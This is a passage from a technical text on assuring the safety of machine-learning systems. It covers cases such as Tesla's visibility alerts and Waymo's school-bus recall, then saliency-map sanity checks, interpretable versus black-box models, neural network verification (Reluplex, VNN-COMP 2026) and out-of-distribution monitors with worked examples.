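The crashes may involve two separate faults. One is in the learned component that detects the vehicle ahead, which might detect it better if trained on more images of glare and fog. But if the sun has washed out the part of an image where the vehicle would appear, more training cannot recover it. The other is in the monitoring system, which should have recognised the problem and warned the driver whatever the cause. The decision to rely on cameras alone is part of the surrounding design. Radar could have supplied information that a blinded camera lacks,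 but whether it would have prevented any of these crashes is unknown.

Tesla has updated the degradation detection system since the first crashes. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA planned to examine how many cars had the update and whether it gives drivers a timely warning.

The agency then sent Tesla more questions about testing, design and the timing of alerts, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relaying a report by Electrek, dates the request to 2 July and gives the deadline as 12 August. According to that account, NHTSA asked for material connected with an internal Tesla document called "radar saves us", and asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its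 sound. If the account is accurate, the change could affect whether drivers notice the warning, though it does not show that anyone missed one because of it.

So far NHTSA has established a pattern it considers serious enough to investigate, but it has not announced a finding that FSD is defective. The driver's legal duty to supervise doesn't settle that question, because a driver who sees the road clearly may have no way of knowing that the cameras' view is poor.

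### Coverage failures, integrity failures, or both

| Case | Condition that was missing | Coverage failure | Integrity failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | Established for the design, unproven for the training data | Established: wrong predictions stood until the last 1.2 seconds |
| Epic sepsis model | Not identified | Possible | Yes for missed patients, though staff had other ways to notice |
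| Waymo and school buses | Stopped buses together with the August predictions | Likely in testing before release | Established for the recalled behaviour; in January a wrong human answer stood |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Glare, fog and dust | Possible | Alleged: late or missing alerts |

Coverage failures are harder to establish afterwards than integrity failures. An investigator can see from a log that a car drove on without a warning. To show that the training data lacked a condition, the investigator needs the data, and even then the gap may not have caused the failure. In the Tempe crash and the school-bus recall, the best documented gaps were in rules and tests written by engineers, so collecting more training images would not have closed them.

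Every row includes an integrity failure, partly because of how these cases came to public attention. If a detector fails in fog but a monitor slows the car in time, there is no crash for an agency to investigate or a journalist to report. Four cases chosen from public records therefore can't show how often coverage failures lead to integrity failures, or how often a safeguard prevents that.

These cases are also a poor guide to how common the failures are. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one in 2 million to one in 9,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because the software changed over time and the route is in the record only because somebody died there.

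Waymo said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in the seven weeks before the fix would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it, so the true number of violations could be much higher. To support its claim to be safer around buses than human drivers, Waymo would need to count violations by both in the same way. Dividing Tesla's nine crashes by the 3.2 million vehicles could understate the risk, because many of those cars may rarely use FSD in fog or glare, and regulators suspect that they don't know of every crash.

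Of these cases, only the sepsis study gives a failure rate. Wong and colleagues counted patients whether or not the alarm had worked, so they could calculate how often it failed at that hospital over those ten months. Calculating a similar rate for Waymo would require counting every stopped bus its cars met, including the ones they waited for.

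## Inspecting the model: explanations, interpretable models and proofs

Epic did not share the design of its sepsis model, so outsiders could judge it only by its alerts. Engineers who have all of a network's parameters can try to work out why it behaves as it does. If they succeed, they may find a weakness before it hurts anyone, even one that their test data would never reveal.

### How a saliency map works

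A saliency map marks the parts of an image that had the most influence on a network's answer. The simplest kind is a gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for one class, such as "pedestrian", and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry shows how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is much like the one used in training, but it measures the effect of changing the pixels instead of the parameters.

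The three-unit network from earlier has two inputs, so its map has two entries. In this table, the score is the sum in the last unit before the network replaces negative values with zero, and the constant in that unit is the original 0.7.

| Patch | Score | Gradient for legs | Gradient for head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in dry weather | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp post | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian under umbrella | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |

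The network missed the woman because her umbrella hid her head. It would have detected her if her head score had been above 0.3. But the map gives her head a value of zero and highlights her legs, the only feature that counted towards detecting her. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and raising her head score from 0 to 0.1 has no effect, because unit 2 stays at zero until the head score passes 0.2. Her map is also the same as the lamp post's, so an engineer can't tell from the maps that one of the two answers is wrong.

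Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. Integrated gradients start from a baseline image b, such as a black one, and average the gradient over the images between the baseline and the real one:

E(x) = (x − b) × average of ∂S/∂x between b and x

This can pick up influences that the gradient at a single point misses. It still gives the woman's head a value of zero if the baseline is zero, because her head score doesn't differ from the baseline. A simpler variant multiplies the gradient by the input. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network.

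### Testing the maps

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Adebayo and colleagues showed how misleading this is. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, even though the edge detector has no connection with the network.

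They then devised two tests. In one, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the map after each layer. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to reproduce more than 95% of them. It could do that only by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

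Gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because randomising the network left their maps almost unchanged. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. The signs of the values changed, so a pixel that had counted for a class might now count against it, but the outline of a bird in one test photograph stayed visible. An engineer could easily mistake such a map from a randomised network for one from a working network.

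*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A failed test may therefore reflect the choice of images as well as the method.

Passing is also weak evidence. A program that scrambled the image in an order calculated from the parameters would pass the first test, but its output would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies that test to an image classifier, finds that the maps change greatly, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which extends both tests to the kind of network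 a car might use, treats them as very basic requirements.

A map can still suggest a useful experiment, which then provides the evidence. If a map highlights the side marker on a chest X-ray, developers can swap the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 detectors.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Even a faithful map helps only if somebody looks at it, recognises a bad reason and overrules the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions either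 alone (231 clinicians) or with explanations that marked parts of the image (226), according to The Hospitalist.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. When the predictions came from models deliberately given a systematic bias, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

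The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations shown to clinicians explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were reviewing cases on a screen. They may take more care with a real patient, but they may also have less time.

Most other evidence is weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was too small to distinguish from chance. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one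 of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to differ for the model's answer to change, were rated best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't measure whether people would reject a wrong answer.

Studies that find a benefit need the same scrutiny. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the model's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would raise their accuracy. If an explanation leads people to follow 95% of the advice instead of 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong, it increases their acceptance of wrong diagnoses as much as correct ones.

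A better test is to show people false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial in which clinicians saw the model's recommended insulin doses with shuffled reasons, without being told of the shuffling. If clinicians trust a dose equally with true and false reasons, they are evidently not using the reasons to check it. The trial used only ten cases, too few to establish whether they do.

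Explanations, like predictions, can get worse at a new site, so a hospital can't assume that explanations validated elsewhere will work equally well for its own staff. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes a model that assesses surgeons' skill. At the hospital that supplied its training data, its explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another, with scores of about 0.54 and 0.47. The two groups scored the same at a second hospital. At a third, the group that had scored lower at the training hospital scored higher, with 0.63 against 0.58.

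Explanations such as saliency maps can help the developers of a pedestrian detector, but they can't protect pedestrians from a moving car, because nobody in the car has time to study them.

### Features and circuits

Some researchers try to read the network's calculation directly instead of marking the image. A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the first one's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A circuit is a group of features that influence one another and together produce part of an answer.

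Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced such circuits in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the effect they predicted.

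The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that such features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values.

Incomplete results are a problem for a safety case. If engineers found a circuit showing that a detector recognised people mainly by their heads, they would know to test it on people with umbrellas or hoods. But if they found no such circuit, they could not conclude that the network had none. Finding a feature also doesn't show that the network uses it, as Kale and Bajwa's results on collapsed lungs illustrate.

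### The patients with asthma

An interpretable model, such as the three-unit network, needs no separate explanation because people can read it as a whole. An engineer can see from the network's formulas that a person with no visible head needs a leg score above 0.9, and can predict the trouble with umbrellas without seeing a picture of one.

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's data. But a model made of readable rules, learned from the same kind of data, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

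*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why researchers chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network for assessing pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. The pattern was real, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers had to assume that the neural network had learned it, and they could not tell what else the network had learned.

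A hypothetical example shows why a test set would not have caught this. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of pneumonia patients with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma is right about the stored records, including test records from any other hospital that gives these patients the same care. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it and withholds intensive care.

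Caruana and colleagues used a more flexible kind of readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each item of data:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A few more terms cover pairs of items. Doctors can view each contribution as a curve or chart, and can correct the one for asthma if it is wrong. On the pneumonia data, this model was about as accurate as the best opaque models in the comparison. But the records don't show how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, so doctors have to supply the right value from other knowledge. Correcting the asthma term may also leave some of the same underestimate of risk in the terms for related items, such as other lung conditions.

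### Rudin and London

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for the general rule in the title of her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misleads in one out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

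She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For data in meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that the difference is often small or absent once people have prepared the data well. For example, a short list of rules based on age and criminal record was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues treated this abundance as a danger, but it may also let developers choose a readable model.

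The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on trials to judge whether such treatments work. Plausible theories about disease have also supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that demanding explanations at the expense of accuracy could hurt patients, and that developers should instead show how reliable a system is for a particular use.

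The asthma case supports Rudin's position. The model would have passed validation on stored records. A trial in which hospitals followed its advice could have exposed the error, but only after they had sent asthma patients home. Someone found the error by reading the rule, which put no patients at risk.

Reading the model exposed the problem, however, because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It would not expose a false pattern that nobody had an opinion about. Engineers could also have tested the neural network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few records and watching the predicted risk fall. But somebody would have had to think of testing asthma, whereas a readable model shows them the rule.

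London's comparison with drugs works best where a trial can measure the failures that matter. Sepsis is common enough for a hospital to check from its own records whether an alarm works, as Wong and colleagues did, and their result would be just as damning if Epic's model were perfectly readable. But a shutdown system may be allowed only one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and no trial can show that it meets that limit. The comparison is also weaker for models that are retrained, because retraining produces a different model, while pills of the same drug all contain the same molecule. Finally, doctors who give lithium can monitor the patient and stop the treatment, but when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is only a second or two to correct the error.

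Rudin's argument is weakest for images. A weighted sum of pixels is readable, but it can't recognise people in different positions. Her research group has built networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, and reported that they identify birds almost as accurately as ordinary networks. A user can see which stored wing the network matched to the wing in a new picture. But a deep network still calculates the similarity, so the user can't see why the two wings were rated as similar.

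Developers can settle part of this dispute for their own product by building both an interpretable model and a black-box model and comparing their accuracy. If the interpretable model is as accurate, they have little reason to use the black box. If it misses five pedestrians in 100 and the black box misses one, interpretability is a poor reason to accept the extra misses. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers justify using any model that is harder to interpret than the task requires, which would at least force them to make this comparison.

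### Proof by intervals

A proof can show that a network never does a particular thing, which neither a map nor a readable rule can show. Verification tools take a range of inputs and a condition on the output, then try to show that no input in the range breaks the condition. They either succeed, find an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or run out of time.

The simplest method calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

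- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) is smallest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂) is smallest at 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and largest at 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9
- the output a + b therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4

These few sums cover infinitely many inputs. If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5, the proof is complete.

If the limit is 1.3, the method fails even though the network meets the requirement. The output can reach 1.4 only if a and b are both at their largest, but a is largest when x₂ is 0.1 and b is largest when x₂ is 0.3. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for a and b depending on the same x₂, and the resulting overestimate tends to grow with every layer.

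One remedy is to split the range. With x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, a is at most 0.5 and b at most 0.8. With x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, a is at most 0.4 and b at most 0.9. In both halves, a + b is at most 1.3, which proves the requirement. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network. Both sums are positive over the whole range, so a + b = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The best current tools combine the two methods.

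### Collision advice for aircraft

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used proof to check 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units that replace negative values with zero. Until then, specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 such units.

Each unit is either active, when it passes its sum on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once a tool has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, which a standard method called simplex can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

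Their algorithm searches for an input that breaks the requirement. It starts with values that satisfy all the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges or conflict with how a unit treats negative sums. It then repairs these violations one at a time. It tries a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when repairs don't settle that unit. In practice it could ignore many units. If the search rules out every possibility, the requirement holds.

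Katz and colleagues proved that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover every combination of speeds and positions in the stated ranges, which no test set does. The flight data that Stefani and colleagues examined for a similar system fell far short of that coverage.

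The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. They are now an easy exercise in the annual competition of verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific situation in which the network breaks the requirement, which is useful to know before the network is used in flight.

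### What the 2026 competition handled

Neural network verification is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. A year later, eleven teams competed on 30 sets with 3,618 individual checks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

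| Network | Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice | Suitable advice throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters | Same answer after slight changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small object detector | At least one correct box after slight changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
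| Small vision transformers | Same answer after slight changes to the image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Same answer after slight changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The largest network is more than 10,000 times the size of a collision-avoidance one. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that verification methods could handle either large networks or changes to many inputs, but not both. That limit has since loosened. Checks on the photo classifier ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

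The counts don't show how robust networks are in general. The organisers of the vision transformer problem set had removed images on which robustness was easy to prove and images for which they had already found a counterexample. The object detector is a cut-down version of a real one and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. No tool proved any of the traffic sign requirements.

Most of these proofs also cover only very small changes. For the indoor objects, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by less than a thousandth of a degree. A picture of a woman under an umbrella differs far more than this from a picture of the same woman without one. Even if a developer proved such a requirement for every image in a test set, the proofs would not cover conditions missing from the test set.

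Developers can train a network so that its answers are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Permitted change to each pixel | Correct on ordinary test images | Correct, with proof that no permitted change alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

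Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly. A carmaker that trained its detector this way might obtain a proof but miss more pedestrians.

### Errors in the proving tools

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Two others gave 94 and 58, and the winner gave one.

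The organisers can usually catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch because the right answer may be unknown. On the vision transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while the winner proved 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool produced a counterexample. But it gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer problems may fail to expose faulty tools.

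The team behind the runner-up, Vibecheck, had an AI programming assistant write the tool over two months. It gave no incorrect answers and finished only slightly behind the winner. Despite these results, the assessor of a safety-critical system would still need evidence about how the tool works. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check, and a small checker would be much easier to trust than a large prover.

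Many proof tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds the result of each step, so an output very close to a limit may fall on the wrong side of it despite the proof. Some tools can account for this rounding. Engineers also have to prove the requirement for the version of the network that they install, because compressing a network changes its parameters.

Aviation companies are interested despite these problems. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Several tools determined whether the networks met each of the 62 requirements set for them. Some of these requirements state how the estimate must change when a measurement shifts in a given direction. EASA and Collins published a joint report on such methods in 2023, but that is far from approving a safety function based on a proof.

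### Requirements that nobody can write down

Engineers could write requirements for the collision-avoidance networks because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, so a condition such as "the other aircraft is far away" can be written as a range of distances. No range of pixel values defines "the picture contains a pedestrian", so the tools can't search for violations of a requirement that depends on it.

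With the constant repaired to 0.55, an engineer can use intervals to prove that the three-unit network reports a pedestrian whenever the leg score is at least 0.8, whatever the head score. Unit 1 is then at least 0.6 and unit 2 at least 0, so the last sum is at least 0.05. The proof therefore covers every umbrella, hood and hat. But it doesn't show that a real person's legs will score at least 0.8. That depends on the earlier processing, which turns pixels into scores, and to prove anything about that processing, the engineer would again have to define legs in terms of pixels.

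Some researchers replace the missing definition with a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The tools treat the two as one network with five inputs and check that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The winner proved 8 of the 21 requirements and found counterexamples for 12.

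This makes it possible to prove something about what a picture shows, but only for pictures the generator can make. If its training images contained no fog, the proof doesn't cover fog. A counterexample also may not show an error in the estimate, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Partial requirements are more modest and easier to defend. Engineers can prove that a detector's answer stays the same under a small change in brightness, or that a controller never commands more than a certain steering angle. Such proofs rule out particular faults completely, which testing can't do. For the rest of the detector's job, engineers still need representative data and a way to notice when the car meets something missing from that data.

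## Catching failures while the system runs

When a car meets something that was missing from its data, the last chance to prevent harm is to detect the problem while the car is driving. A run-time monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a running component and raises an alarm or switches to a fallback if it detects a problem. In the case of the woman under the umbrella, a monitor would have to flag the detector's empty list as unreliable without having the correct answer.

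Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in only a few training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign that was in the training data. A monitor that checks only whether the car is still in Europe would miss both the rare sign and the badly learned one.

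### How detectors score an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and rejects it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score usually comes from the network's confidence, its internal values, or disagreement among several networks.

A classifier turns its raw scores z into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest detector rejects an input if the classifier's largest share is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain the flaw in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane. It has to divide 100% between the two animals. If the raw scores are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", "cat" gets 95%, but only because the picture fits "cat" much better than "dog". The detector may therefore accept the aeroplane. It can also reject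 a blurred picture of a real cat if the largest share is low, even though the classifier knows cats.

Distance detectors use features, the values in the network's last layer before the output. Training images of the same class form a cluster, and the detector measures how far a new image is from the centre of the nearest one. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

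Here h is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list for the class, and Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If two unrelated features normally vary by 2 and 0.1, a difference of 1 counts as 0.5 for the first and 10 for the second.

The three-unit network from earlier shows how this can fail. Its features are the outputs of units 1 and 2. For simplicity, the table uses ordinary distance.

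| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distance from the lamp post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian under umbrella | 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian in dry weather | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

By this measure, the woman under the umbrella looks like a typical lamp post. None of the network's features represent umbrellas, so the distances between them cannot show that the umbrella is new.

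The same thing happens in large networks. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the detector will not recognise it as new. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

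Li and colleagues also tested how much a better distance rule could achieve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It still could not clearly separate the difficult ones, even with unfamiliar examples that a real monitor could never have. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, and engineers don't know in advance which directions they will need.

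An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. If five networks score a patch at 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, their disagreement is a warning. An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues gives this idea some support. They trained 50 networks from different random starting values, and the networks' accuracy varied far more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. But if none of the networks was trained on images of a tilted umbrella, all five may score the woman at 0.08, and there will be no disagreement to serve as a warning. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles adequate for verification and for systems with a low safety integrity level, but not for most safety-critical uses at run time.

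A monitor for an object detector can score the boxes that the detector draws, but a missed pedestrian has no box. To catch the miss, the monitor has to assess the whole image or every part of it.

### What the benchmarks show

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts. The table shows results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) for a detector built on a model that compares images with text.

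| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Close-ups of textures | 18.17% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | NINCO, objects outside those classes | 60.90% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | Handwritten digits | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | CIFAR-10, other small photographs | 60.10% |

The detector rejects handwritten digits almost perfectly, but it accepts most photographs that resemble the familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues list this gap between distant and near cases as an open problem. They say it is hard to close because a detector sensitive enough to notice subtle differences in meaning also tends to react to noise and small changes in conditions.

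*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) presents an even harder benchmark. The work started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that a recent relabelling had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators examined each image using reverse image searches and a language model's description. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that the original labels called an electric ray. Another 962 contained an object from one of the classes, and the annotators could not decide about the remaining 980.

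Rozumnyi and colleagues then combined eight ordinary classifiers with 21 detectors. The best pair accepted 64.4% of the 655 unfamiliar images as familiar. They also tried models that compare images with text, but no combination of any kind accepted less than 51%. These images are close to a worst case, because people had mistaken them for familiar objects when ImageNet was built. On NINCO, the best detector for one of the classifiers had an error rate 3.8 times lower. Still, objects that resemble familiar ones are also the most likely to get a confident wrong answer.

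Developers can't choose a detector by its benchmark ranking alone. *SABRE* (2026) reports that detectors based on confidence did best on natural photographs but worse than chance on images of tissue, where they scored familiar tissue as stranger than real outliers. Detectors based on the density of the training data remained reliable on the tissue images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector varied with the type of image and could also change when the underlying model was replaced.

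### An assumption nobody can check before release

A team therefore has to test a detector on its own product. The National Academies point out that this is paradoxical, because a team that can collect pictures of an unfamiliar object will usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer unfamiliar. One way around this is to keep some of the unfamiliar objects out of training. The team trains the detector with a growing number of the others, measures how well it finds the held-out objects at each step, and extrapolates from the results.

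This estimate is valid only if the novelties held back for testing are representative of those the system will meet later. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. A team that has never thought of umbrellas, for example, will not hold them back. Experience after deployment helps only with novelties that somebody notices.

Detecting that the system has left its operating domain is easier, because engineers have written down where the domain ends. They can collect examples from just outside it, such as heavy rain for a car approved only for light rain, and train a classifier to distinguish them from examples inside it. The classifier will still make mistakes, and if it classifies heavy rain as light, the car will keep driving in conditions its developers excluded.

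### One real alarm in 527

Suppose 100 of a million frames are unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar frames | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar frames | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only one alarm in 527 is genuine. At 30 frames a second, a million frames take about nine hours, and the car would have about three false alarms every two seconds. If it braked for each one, it would be useless and probably dangerous to the cars behind it. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. A stricter threshold would lower the rate, but it would also miss more unfamiliar frames.

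A monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 times. But successive frames are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two. Waiting also uses up time the car may need for braking.

The error rates also don't measure danger directly. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A car may handle an unfamiliar coat colour well but miss a pedestrian in a scene that resembles thousands of its training images. A better test of a monitor is how many of the component's dangerous errors it catches in time.

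### Calibration and conformal prediction

Planning software can use a component's confidence only if the component is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence should be right. The medical model Qwen was very badly calibrated. Its answers about collapsed lungs had an average confidence of 97.6%, but only half of them were right.

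The National Academies recommend that every learned component report a calibrated uncertainty. For instance, if software predicts with 99% confidence that a pedestrian will go to one of a set of places next, such predictions should be right 99% of the time. Calibration needs fairly little data, but the data should match the conditions of use as closely as possible.

A component can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

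Split conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Developers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use for training. For each one they calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the share the network gave to the correct answer, so s is large when the network did badly. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and choose a threshold q by the quantile rule:

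q = the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the permitted fraction of misses. For a new image, the program reports every answer whose share is at least 1 − q.

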